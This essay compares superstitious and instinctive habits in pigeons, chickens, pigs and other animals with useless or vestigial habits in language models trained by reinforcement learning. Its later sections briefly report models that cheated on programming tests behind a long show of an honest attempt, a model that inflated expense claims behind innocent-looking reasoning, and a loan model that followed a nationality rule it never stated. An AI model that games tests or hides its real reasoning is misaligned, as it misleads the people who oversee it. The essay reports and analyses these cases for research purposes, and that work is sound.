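Staddon and Simmelhag's records do not rule out a short-lived effect. The birds' behaviour was much more variable in the first three sessions, when three of the four had no single terminal response. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, doubted that experiments on settled behaviour replicate Skinner's. Staddon and Simmelhag thought that Skinner may sometimes have been watching interim activities. Early in training, these include jumping, vigorous flapping and peculiar head movements,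 and can be more striking than the terminal response. They recognised that the hopping bird does not fit this suggestion, because it kept hopping until each meal arrived.

### Pigeons at the wall

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments to find out why the two earlier papers disagreed. They used a larger chamber, so that a bird facing the feeder was not also facing a nearby corner, and trained student observers to score the behaviour every three seconds.

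| | Skinner | Staddon and Simmelhag | Timberlake and Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, compared with free feeding | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Usual time between free meals | 15 seconds | 12 seconds, or 8 on average | 15 seconds |
| Length of training | Not reported | Months | Usually 20 days |
| Behaviour before food | Different in each bird | Pecking at the feeder wall | Stepping, bobbing and bumping at the feeder wall |

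Within the first two sessions of the first experiment, all four birds began doing almost the same things. They often circled away from the feeder after eating, then came back and moved along its wall, stepping from side to side, bobbing their heads, swinging their necks and bumping the wall with their breasts. These movements include nearly all of Skinner's rituals, but as parts of a routine that the birds shared. Timberlake and Lucas did see individual differences, with some birds swinging their necks more and others scratching more.

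The experimenters then tried to change the routine by changing which behavior came before the food. Two birds first learned to peck the wall for food and two learned to turn in circles, which should have given those movements an advantage once food came regardless of what the birds did. Both habits faded quickly and the usual routine replaced them. In another experiment, four birds had 12 sessions without food, by the end of which they stood almost motionless. The same routine returned when the food did, whereas Skinner's bird had changed from hopping to walking after its second extinction.

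Rewarding the birds for staying near the feeder wall did not consistently make them stay there more. Withholding food when they were near it had more effect, but all four birds in that experiment still developed the wall routine at first, and one kept it up. The penalty shifted the other three to standing off to one side or circling, which were other behaviors in the small repertoire Timberlake and Lucas had already seen in birds fed regardless of what they did.

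These birds rarely pecked, which fits poorly with Staddon and Simmelhag's account. Timberlake and Lucas got some pecking by training for 50 sessions or by using a different breed, and they suggest that breed explains part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because the four birds that Staddon and Simmelhag gave free food were white Carneaux, the breed that Timberlake and Lucas mostly used. Staddon and Simmelhag's longer training and shorter intervals are more likely reasons.

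Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the routines come from the way pigeons look for food. Wild pigeons often eat briefly in one spot and then walk on, which makes sense if seeds are scattered nearby. In the laboratory the next meal always comes from the same hole, so circling away from it is useless. When the researchers moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of the four birds walked around it with their heads down, much like pigeons foraging on the ground. The wall routine resembles the way young pigeons beg for food, but Timberlake and Lucas left open the question of what explains it.

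The rituals differ between species in a way that coincidence alone would not produce, which supports the foraging account. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes an experiment in which doves given free food behaved much like pigeons, while chickens almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging.

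### The case for Skinner

Skinner wrote in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* that he was still "quite sure" of his original observation and had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. He said a hungry pigeon fed every 20 seconds would soon show "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography", meaning that nobody could predict its form. But a lecture demonstration shows the early stage of training, when Staddon and Simmelhag also found the most variety, and it cannot show whether coincidence caused the ritual.

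Neuringer (1970) provided better evidence in *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*. He rewarded untrained pigeons for their first three pecks at a key, then gave them free food for about 50 sessions, and they kept pecking throughout. Three earned rewards had apparently started a habit that lasted for months, even though the food no longer depended on it. FORRT's entry of the same title in an atlas of replications lists a successful repeat from 1989.

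However, pigeons peck for food anyway, so pecking is a poor response for testing whether free food can maintain an arbitrary habit. In several other experiments reviewed by Ingvarsson and Fernandez, pecking fell when the food became free, often almost to zero. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that a lit key is a natural target, and that food keeps prompting pecks at it once a bird has learned to aim there. If they are right, Neuringer's three rewards directed the pecking to the key, and it could then continue even if pecks did not happen to coincide with food.

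### Free rewards for people

Ono (1987), in *Superstitious behavior in humans*, put 20 students one at a time in front of three levers and a counter. The counter added a point every 30 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, and a red lamp and a short buzz accompanied each point. The levers had no effect on the points, and nobody told the students to do anything in particular. Only three of the 20 developed persistent superstitious behaviour.

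People can also form theories about what they are doing, which makes such results hard to interpret. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment by Aeschleman and colleagues, who asked people to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, although nothing they did had any effect. People who saw the word only once every six minutes felt more in control than people who saw it every six seconds. Those who rarely saw it may have concluded that whatever they were doing worked, and such a belief could maintain a ritual without accidental reinforcement.

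Therapists have unintentionally tested Skinner's theory in practice. To reduce problem behaviour such as self-injury, they sometimes give a patient attention, food or breaks on a timetable, regardless of what the patient does. If accidental reinforcement were powerful, this should often strengthen the behaviour they want to reduce. After a talk on the method in 1997, one behaviour analyst called the approach unrealistic, apparently with Skinner's pigeons in mind. But the treatment generally works, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez found no applied study in which a patient developed a superstitious ritual. Therapists usually measure only a few kinds of behaviour, though, so they could miss a harmless new habit.

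### What coincidence can still explain

Animals do develop regular, useless behaviour when given free food, as Skinner described. His explanation, that the food reinforces whatever the animal happens to be doing when it arrives, is less well supported, because most of what pigeons do in the long run seems to come from behaviour they already had. Coincidence is a more plausible explanation when an animal or person really is earning a reward and does something unnecessary along the way.

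Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave people two buttons. Presses on the first earned a reward every 30 seconds on average, and presses on the second never earned anything. Many people kept pressing the second button, often shortly before a rewarded press on the first. The researchers then added a delay so that a press on the first button could not be rewarded immediately after a press on the second. Presses on the second button decreased or stopped.

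This is more convincing than a ritual that appears alongside free food, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the timing. Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that the new arrangement may have affected people in other ways. Even so, the result is what one would expect if a reward strengthens several recent actions, including some that did not earn it, which is a failure of credit assignment.

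A rewarded movement can also have unnecessary features. Guthrie and Horton (1938), in *Cats in a puzzle box*, filmed cats that had to press against an upright pole to open a door and reach food. The cats dropped most of their needless movements, but each ended up pushing the pole in its own stereotyped way. Any push that opened the door brought the same food, so reward could have preserved whichever style a cat happened to use first.

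The pole makes this hard to judge, however, because cats rub against furniture and people's legs without any food reward, and rubbing against the pole would open the door just as pushing it would. One can tell a learned style from an old habit by watching cats that gain nothing by touching the pole.

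## Useless habits in models trained by reward

Guthrie and Horton could only guess why each cat pushed the pole in its own way. Researchers who train a language model have the training rule as a formula, so they can calculate when a reward will strengthen an action that did not help produce it. They can also delete part of what the model writes and see whether the model still succeeds.

### Two actions that earn the same reward

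Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, and gets a reward of 1 whichever it picks. It is in much the same position as Skinner's pigeons, whose food came by the clock. Its policy depends on one adjustable number, θ, called a logit, which gives action A the probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The logit starts at 0, so A and B each have a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, the policy gradient formula adds 1 − p to the logit when the program picks A and subtracts p when it picks B, where p is the current probability of picking A.

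| Choices so far | Logit | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A, A | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| A, A, A | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| A, B | −0.12 | 0.47 |

After the program picks A once, its probability of picking A again rises to 0.62, although B would have earned just as much. About 44 runs in 100 will begin with the same action three times in a row, compared with 25 in 100 if each choice were a fair coin flip.

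However, the expected change in the logit is zero at every stage, because the program adds 1 − p with probability p and subtracts p with probability 1 − p. In the last row of the table, a single B after one A more than undoes the effect of the A, because the rarer action changes the logit more.

In Skinner's explanation of superstition, each time an action coincides with food, another coincidence becomes more likely. In the formula, a common action also collects more rewards, but each reward strengthens it less. These two effects balance, so the program develops a ritual only by chance.

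Chance can still produce a strong preference, though. If the probability of A reaches 0.99, the program will pick B only about once in a hundred choices, and one B will lower the probability of A only to about 0.97. The preference can therefore last a very long time, even though it has never increased the program's reward.

A baseline of 1 prevents this, because every advantage is then zero. But a baseline removes only the predictable part of the reward. Suppose a coin toss sets the reward at 0 or 2, regardless of the action. The average is still 1, but each attempt now has an advantage of 1 or −1, so the logit drifts randomly again. Researchers have deliberately given language models random rewards, but a useless remark in an ordinary answer is rewarded in a similar way, because its reward depends on the rest of the answer.

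### How the words of an answer share credit

For example, a model might answer the same question ten times and get it right five times. A correct answer earns 1 and the baseline is 0.5, so every word in a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.5 and every word in a wrong answer gets −0.5. Four of the ten answers open with "Let me think carefully", which doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

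The advantages in a batch add up to zero, so the net push on the phrase is the sum of the advantages of the answers that contain it. The push is 1 if three of those four answers happen to be right and −1 if only one is. Pushes that come from luck tend to cancel over many batches, so after a hundred batches their total is typically about ten times the push from a single batch. A phrase that really helps gets most of its pushes in the same direction, so its total after a hundred batches is nearer a hundred times the average push.

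The effects of reward on a useless word can still average out when the word correlates with success, because what matters is how the word compares with the alternatives at the same point in the text. Suppose the model tends to write "clearly" just after it finds the right method. Correct answers will contain "clearly" more often than wrong ones. But among attempts that have already found the method, those that continue with "clearly" do no better than the rest, so the increases and decreases in the word's probability at that point cancel out. "Clearly" will become more common overall, but only because the model finds the right method more often.

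Under the simple formula, training consistently raises or lowers a word's probability only if choosing that word at that point changes the chance of success. Real training departs from this formula. Programs often limit the size of each update, so the increases and decreases for other words no longer cancel exactly. The same weights also affect many situations, so training a model to be more talkative where that helps may make it more talkative elsewhere too.

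Training can leave a useless phrase in place without strengthening it. A model may have picked up the phrase from its pretraining text, or the phrase may have helped early in training and stopped mattering later. In either case, the phrase will tend to stay unless it lowers the reward.

### The loan officer

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report that a model learned to follow a rule that it almost never stated. They trained a chat model with seven billion weights to approve or reject invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the person's age, sex, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. They instructed the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, and to write out its analysis before its recommendation. In the main experiment, however, the training program counted "approve" as correct for every Canadian and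 "reject" for every American.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendation matched the applicant's nationality 99.5 per cent of the time. The model never gave nationality as a reason in its written analysis. It used the word "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9 per cent of answers, up from 42.8 per cent before training, usually only while summarising the application.

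The applicant's nationality did change the analysis in another way. When Arditi and colleagues submitted the same 65-year-old administrator once as a Canadian and once as an American, the model treated his $1,090 annual deficit as minor when he was Canadian and as a serious risk when he was American.

Caleb Biddulph, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, draws on results like these in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025). He argues that much of what reasoning models write is left over from training, like an organ that an animal no longer uses. Early on, the model approves some Canadians by chance, and training strengthens whatever analysis came before those approvals. Meanwhile the model learns to go straight from "Canadian" to "approve". After that, it gets no more reward for stating the rule than for leaving it out, so the reward doesn't push the model to add the statement or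 to drop the irrelevant analysis.

Arditi and colleagues also tried other rules, and the results support part of Biddulph's argument. Before training, they measured how often the model was right when it used the relevant fact in its analysis. Training tended to make the model mention the fact more if using it went with correct answers, and less if using it went with wrong ones. For example, one rule approves only people who spend more than they earn. A model that discusses income will normally count overspending against an applicant and get the answer wrong, so training favours analyses that discuss something else. The changes were small, and Arditi and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because it is hard to judge when an analysis really uses a fact.

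In this example, the irrelevant analysis helped at first because talking about an applicant's degree kept the model away from the obvious wrong answer. It became unnecessary only if the model later learned the rule well enough to do without it.

### Taking the reasoning away

Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar recommendations if it had to answer at once, and Arditi ran the test for him.

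| Condition | Recommendations that followed the nationality rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its analysis first | 99.5% |
| No analysis, original instructions | 73.6% |
| No analysis, instructions ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial, because the model could usually do the task without it. He thinks the remaining loss came from putting the model in a situation that was not in its training.

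These figures are less impressive once we allow for guessing. The applicants were equally likely to be Canadian or American, so a coin toss would score about 50 per cent. The model scored 49.5 points above that with its analysis and 23.6 or 31.3 points above it without, so it kept 48 or 63 per cent of its margin over guessing when it wrote nothing. It may have lost the rest because the situation was unfamiliar, as Biddulph believes, or because the analysis had been helping. Training the model a little further without the analysis might settle this, because it should recover quickly if unfamiliarity was the only problem.

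Another test suggests that the written analysis affects the recommendation. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 answers whose analysis did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality, kept the old analysis and asked for a new recommendation. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same. The model was mostly following the written analysis, even when this contradicted the rule it had learned.

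The discussion under *Do models say what they learn?* suggests how both results could be true. One commenter argued that the model chooses a recommendation as soon as it reads the nationality, writes an analysis to match, and then uses the analysis as a record of the decision. This record was always reliable in training, so nothing taught the model to ignore it. On this view, changing the nationality while keeping the finished analysis is an unnatural test, and longer or more varied training would make the model rely on the analysis less. Another commenter pointed out that an analysis often ends with a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay, so it would be odd for the recommendation to change when only the nationality does.

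Arditi and colleagues then let the model add to the old analysis before it answered, and 75 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the analysis and let the model write a new one, only 37 per cent stayed the same. In one case the model added a single sentence about the applicant's relatively high income and changed "reject" to "accept". This fits the idea that the model builds up a record as it writes, and it makes the analysis look more like an indirect way of reaching the answer than a ritual. The model might be able to reach the answer more directly, but writing the analysis does lead to the reward.

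The reward function gave up to 2 points for a correct recommendation and up to another half point for putting the reasoning and recommendation in the required format. Training therefore rewarded the model for writing an analysis, whether or not it needed one, and left the content almost entirely up to the model.

### Making useless words cost something

A commenter on Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if developers penalised length, rewarded only results and tested the model on the kind of task it had trained on. Some of Biddulph's other examples don't meet these conditions. In one, OpenAI penalised a model for mentioning its plan to cheat on programming tests, and the model learned to write a long attempt at an honest solution before cheating anyway.

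Biddulph agrees that a length penalty would probably remove most useless reasoning. Even a small one should, because it consistently favors shorter reasoning, while the effects of luck vary in direction. But he advises against it, since a model that has to save words might compress its reasoning into a form that people can't read. He also concedes that the loan task is simple enough for a model to do without writing anything, unlike many other tasks. For a long proof, he expects the model to need some of its written steps but still write more than it needs.

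Another commenter described a possibly clearer case. A model that filed expense claims got more reward for larger claims, but lost reward if it openly planned to lie. It learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and then inflate the amounts. When the commenter scrambled or deleted the reasoning, the model still inflated its claims. The comment gives no figures, but if the description is right, this reasoning was much closer to useless than the loan officer's.

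### Whether each step of reasoning matters

The loan experiments remove or replace large pieces of reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step. They stopped a model after each step of a mathematical solution and had it finish the problem 50 times from there. The value of the text so far is the share of these continuations that reach a given answer. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

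In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking remarks that it might have made a mistake. The first did not change its chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second led to a sign error in a point's position and raised that chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent confident that it had changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. They used 180 problems from six sets and three main models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Consequential steps were fairly rare. Solutions to the hardest problems almost always had at least one, but many solutions to easy problems had none, presumably because the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote next. Other AI models that read the solutions were poor at identifying the consequential steps, especially in solutions that ended correctly.

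A step with no advantage can still be useful. If a model nearly always writes a particular calculation at some point, the expected result already takes that calculation into account, so writing it doesn't change the expected result. Deleting the calculation and preventing the model from writing it again might still ruin the answer.

Researchers who delete steps from models' reasoning also find that many are redundant. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in July 2026, describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions. The models did almost as well after the researchers cut half the steps. In another experiment, a model performed no worse on a formal task after researchers replaced its correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant reasoning.

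However, even meaningless text can help. The article also describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, so any extra words let it do more calculation before it answers. Even if text looks pointless to a reader, the model might therefore do worse without it.

These studies mostly used small or open models. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that such results may not apply to the newest commercial systems, whose full reasoning the companies keep private. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the critical papers from the summer of 2025 and said one set of results, from Apple, came from a quirk of now-obsolete models.

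### Reasoning that people cannot read

A 2025 paper by Arun Jose reported that several reasoning models often wrote reasoning that hardly looked like language, and that their accuracy fell considerably when they had to answer without the unreadable parts. This suggests that the unreadable text helped the models answer correctly.

The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that a technical fault caused at least part of the unreadable text. Many companies host DeepSeek's R1, an openly available Chinese model, and some set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated Jose's R1 experiment through a different company, with the same questions and the same AI judge. The average illegibility score fell from about 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5. The share of fully correct answers rose from 36.6 to 40.5 per cent. On the questions where Jose's copy of R1 had been least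 readable, it was wrong 78 per cent of the time, while nostalgebraist's copy was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

Jose replied that this was "pretty convincing" and that his paper had not properly supported some of its claims. He still thinks models get some use out of unreadable text, and he noted that it could help a model even if readable reasoning would help more. But most of R1's gibberish doesn't seem to have been a habit or a code.

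A stranger case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its reasoning included phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 LessWrong post, Biddulph doubts that o3 wrote this way for efficiency, since repeating a word wastes space. He thinks the model's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

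Another participant, who had worked on a study of o3's reasoning, blames much of the repetition on later safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on examples of reasoning. An earlier version of o3 repeated itself far less, although some of its words had already changed meaning. If the safety training is to blame, reward may explain the shifts in meaning but not the most bizarre passages. Nostalgebraist objects that no other company's model writes reasoning nearly as strange as o3's, even though some of those models probably had more reinforcement learning, so o3's style may come from peculiarities of OpenAI's training. The reply is that other companies may have trained their models to write readable reasoning, but outsiders can't check whether they did. Nostalgebraist points out that a theory that fits readable and unreadable models equally well doesn't predict much.

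### Models that drift apart

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested drift under more controlled conditions by training three small models on school mathematics problems. They rewarded some copies for correct final answers, regardless of their reasoning, and trained others to imitate written solutions. They repeated each kind of training five times for each model. They then showed three other models parts of the resulting solutions, without the questions, and asked them to guess each solution's final answer.

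For two of the three models, Llama and Gemma, readers found the copies trained by reward harder to follow. These copies were also harder for one another to follow than the imitating copies were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each copy trained by reward had drifted in its own direction. This would be the kind of individual difference that Skinner reported in his pigeons and that Timberlake and Lucas mostly failed to find. However, ordinary bad writing would also confuse every reader, so the result doesn't clearly show that each copy had its own style.

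The third model, Qwen, showed almost no drift. It could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had more to learn. Sullivan and Koller therefore suggest that drift is a side effect of learning something new by reward. This is still a guess, because the evidence comes from only three models, each with at most 1.5 billion weights, and one set of problems.

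They also checked that the models used their reasoning to reach their answers. The drifting copies therefore resemble Guthrie and Horton's cats more than Skinner's pigeons. The copies had to reason, but any wording that led to the right answer earned the same reward, just as any push on the pole opened the door for the cats.

Sullivan and Koller go further and offer a proof that limiting drift must also limit reward. They measure drift as the distance between the model's probabilities and those of human language, and they count the final answers as well as the reasoning. On this measure, a model that becomes certain of the right answer will drift without limit, even if it writes ordinary English. They acknowledge that a change in the answers alone could produce the effect, so the proof doesn't show that the wording has to become strange. There is some practical evidence that limiting drift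 lowers performance. When DeepSeek penalised an early version of R1 for mixing languages, its reasoning became more readable but it performed worse.

### Where the goblins came from

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of using goblins, gremlins and similar creatures as metaphors in answers that had nothing to do with folklore. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company first noticed this in November 2025 but was not very worried. The habit became harder to ignore after GPT-5.4.

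ChatGPT then let users choose a personality. One option, Nerdy, came with instructions for the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

The instruction contained no mention of goblins, so it did not explain everything. OpenAI used its coding agent to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined.

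Under the Nerdy instruction, mentioning a goblin apparently raised the model's score, so the goblins were not superstitious behaviour in Skinner's sense. The reward really did depend on the behaviour, although OpenAI had not intended it to. The law of effect explains the goblins as easily as it explains the bicycle that rode in circles.

OpenAI's comparison doesn't quite prove that the words themselves raised the score. An answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and those may have raised the score instead. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a duller word, change nothing else and score the answer again, but OpenAI does not describe one. But the comparison held the task constant, and a general reward for playfulness would not obviously favour goblins over puns.

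The habit also spread to answers where the Nerdy reward did not apply. OpenAI used that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction. Similarly, a pigeon that has learned to peck a disk of one colour will also peck disks of similar colours, which psychologists call generalisation. The goblins in these other answers are closer to a useless habit, but they became common because of a reward the model earned elsewhere, not because of coincidence.

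OpenAI then seems to have strengthened the habit without rewarding it. The company uses some of its models' outputs as examples for later models to imitate, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. A model trained on these examples learns to treat each "goblin" in them as the correct next word, whether or not the word was ever rewarded. The search also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

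OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the reused examples, so it is uncertain how much each cause contributed. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Reward could strengthen the model's use of the word only if the model already used it occasionally.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered those mentions out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress these mentions.

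## Instinctive drift in trained animals

OpenAI's models seem to have lost no reward in training because of the goblins, and for a time the goblins probably earned them reward. But some of the animals that Keller and Marian Breland trained had habits that lost them food. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes five cases in detail and attributes them to instinct. Ten years earlier, the Brelands had published an entirely optimistic report on their work with animals.

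### Five exhibits

For one display, the Brelands needed a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before its food came. More than half of the chickens began scratching at the platform, and the scratching became more persistent when the wait was longer. About another quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots.

The Brelands changed their plans and built an exhibit around the scratching. A bantam pulled a rubber loop, which started a four-note tune, then stepped onto a disc and scratched about twice a second until the feeder worked. Visitors thought it had turned on a jukebox and was dancing. The chicken only had to stand on the disc for 15 seconds, and it might make more than 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a working day of about three hours.

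In the second case, the Brelands wanted to display a tame raccoon putting money in a piggy bank. It easily learned to pick up a coin for food. When they introduced a metal box for the coin, the raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. Once they required two coins for each reward, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no reward but got worse with time, and the Brelands gave up the display.

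In the third exhibit, a hen pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule with a toy inside. The capsule rolled down a slide, and the hen had to knock it off the end with a peck or two to get her food. After a few correct pecks, a good 20 per cent of the chickens instead started dragging capsules back into the cage and pounding them on the floor. Some birds pulled in more than half of their capsules, although they got no food for those. Earlier in training, when the trainer set each capsule in place by hand, the birds had pecked them off without difficulty. This behaviour almost always began after the capsules started rolling.

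Other hens played baseball from a cage beside a miniature field. Each hen pulled a loop to swing the bat, and if the ball reached the back fence, a feeder at the far end of the cage gave her food. The hens played well until the Brelands removed the cage to photograph them. Then, as soon as the ball moved, the hens jumped onto the field and chased it, pecking it in every direction, and the Brelands had to put the cage back. The hens had never been able to reach the ball with the cage in place, and chasing it never earned them food.

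The pigs are the best-known case. Each pig carried large wooden coins to a bank several feet away and got food after every four or five. It worked fast and neatly at first, but slowed down over weeks or months. It still ran eagerly to each coin, but on the way back it would drop the coin, root it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them much hungrier strengthened the rooting. One pig became so slow that it no longer earned enough to eat in a day.

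The Brelands chose these examples "more or less at random" from a great number of failures. They mention several others, including whales that swallowed the balls they were meant to play with, cats that would not leave the feeder and rabbits that would not go to it. Because all of these examples are failures, they cannot show how often training fails, and the Brelands give no overall rate. They report percentages for only two of the chicken tasks. They say that the rooting appeared in pig after pig, but not how many pigs they trained.

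The minor cases also probably do not all have the same cause. For example, some hamsters that stopped working in a glass case after four or five rewards may have stopped out of fear.

### What the Brelands concluded

The Brelands recognised all five habits as part of how each species gets food. Chickens scratch the ground before they eat, and they hammer at seed pods and insects. Pigs root for food, and a raccoon's rubbing might remove the shell of a crayfish.

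Keller and Marian Breland stated instinctive drift as a general principle, which they shortened to "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." They held that when an animal has a strong instinctive behaviour close to the one it has learned, continued training will move it towards the instinctive one, even if this delays or prevents the reward.

The law of effect could not easily explain these cases. Psychologists generally expected animals to find the easiest way to a reward, but rooting a coin takes more effort than carrying it. Rooting also delayed the food, when a pig could have carried its coins straight to the bank and eaten immediately, as it had done for weeks. More practice should have made the useless movements rarer, as it did for Thorndike's cats, but the pigs made more of them. Hunger also made the pigs slower, though it should have made finishing quickly more rewarding.

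The Brelands blamed psychologists' unstated assumptions that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species don't matter, and that a trainer can connect any response to any stimulus about equally easily. After 14 years of training animals, they rejected all three. They wrote that nobody could adequately predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and way of life in the wild.

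The five cases do not fit the definition of drift equally well. Only the pigs clearly got worse after a long period of success. The raccoon had trouble as soon as the box was introduced, and the baseball hens changed their behavior as soon as the cage was removed. These animals also lost food by acting on instinct, but the change was not gradual.

The evidence that each habit was instinctive also varies, and the raccoon's habit is the best documented. *The problem of raccoon intelligence in behaviourist America* (Pettit, 2009) reports that Linnaeus classified the species as *Ursus lotor*, the washing bear, in 1758 because captive raccoons reportedly kept dunking their food in water. People had therefore described something like this behaviour two centuries before anybody rewarded a raccoon for handling coins. For the other animals, the Brelands relied mainly on the habits' resemblance to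 instinctive behaviour. They do not describe giving wooden coins to untrained pigs, which would have shown whether pigs root any such object or only one they associate with food.

A defender of the law of effect could reply that rooting is itself a reward. It seems to meet Thorndike's definition of a satisfying state of affairs. On this view the pig is choosing between two rewards, and hunger may make both more attractive. But Staddon's objection to invented rewards applies here too if the only evidence that rooting is rewarding is that the pig does it. It would be fairer to test whether pigs learn to press a lever for the chance to root a coin. Even if they did, the Brelands would still be right that the trainer's food was not the only thing controlling the pig.

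### The chicken that lost nothing

The dancing chicken is the hardest case to classify. Its scratching took effort but did not delay its food, because the timer ran for 15 seconds whether the bird scratched or stood still. The Brelands expected followers of Skinner to call this superstition and conceded that the explanation was possible. They put the chicken first to whet readers' "explanatory appetite" before the raccoon.

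Skinner's theory could explain the scratching if food happened to follow it early in training. The habit could then sustain itself, because the animal loses no food by scratching.

But if the habit had arisen by coincidence, the chickens should have differed more. Over half settled on the same movement, one that chickens use to find food. The chickens given free food in the experiment that Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe did much the same. Skinner's account also implies that a longer wait should weaken the ritual, but the Brelands found that it made the scratching more persistent.

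Instinct therefore seems the better explanation of why the chickens scratched. Coincidence may still have helped sustain the scratching once it started, and the Brelands did no experiment that could separate the two. The scratching is also weaker evidence against the law of effect than the pigs' behavior, because it never lowered the chickens' reward. A theory of reward can allow for harmless habits of any origin, but it has much more difficulty explaining why a hungry pig earns less food the longer it trains.

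### Pigeons that needed no trainer

The Brelands named instinctive drift but did not explain how it worked. Experimenters usually had to shape each pigeon by hand to peck a key, and a better explanation began with an attempt to save that labour. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, lit the key briefly and then delivered grain whatever the bird did, and the pigeons began to peck the key.

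*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) reports that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at least once within 160 trials, and most of them first pecked between trials 20 and 40. Birds that got the food before the light, or the light and the food at unrelated times, did not peck reliably. The pigeons apparently had to learn that the light meant food was coming.

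Accidental reinforcement can't explain a bird's first peck, because food can't strengthen a peck that hasn't happened yet. A supporter of Skinner's theory might still argue that the food had shaped the bird without a trainer, by accidentally reinforcing first its looks at the key and then its movements towards it, until the bird was close enough to peck.

Williams and Williams tested the role of reward more directly in 1969. They lit the key for six seconds and then gave grain, unless the pigeon pecked the key while it was lit. Ten pigeons worked under this rule from the start, so pecking the lit key could never lead directly to food. All ten began to peck, and nine kept doing it. Other pigeons had first earned food by pecking. When they were switched to the new rule, they pecked only slightly less and continued for over 1,000 trials.

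The idea for this test came from an experiment in which Sheffield withheld food from dogs whenever they salivated at the signal. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials. A dog's failure to stop salivating isn't surprising, but pecking looks much more voluntary, and psychologists had treated it as a model of behaviour controlled by its consequences.

The rule that pecking cancels the food partly limits its own effect, because whenever the pigeon fails to peck, food follows the light and renews the connection between them. This makes the bird more likely to peck next time. If it pecked on every trial, it would never see food after the light, and the light would lose its appeal.

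Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, gave pigeons a red key on which pecks cancelled the food and a white key on which pecks did not affect it. They matched the amount of food on the two keys, so that only the rule differed. The pigeons were sensitive to the rule, but they still pecked the red key.

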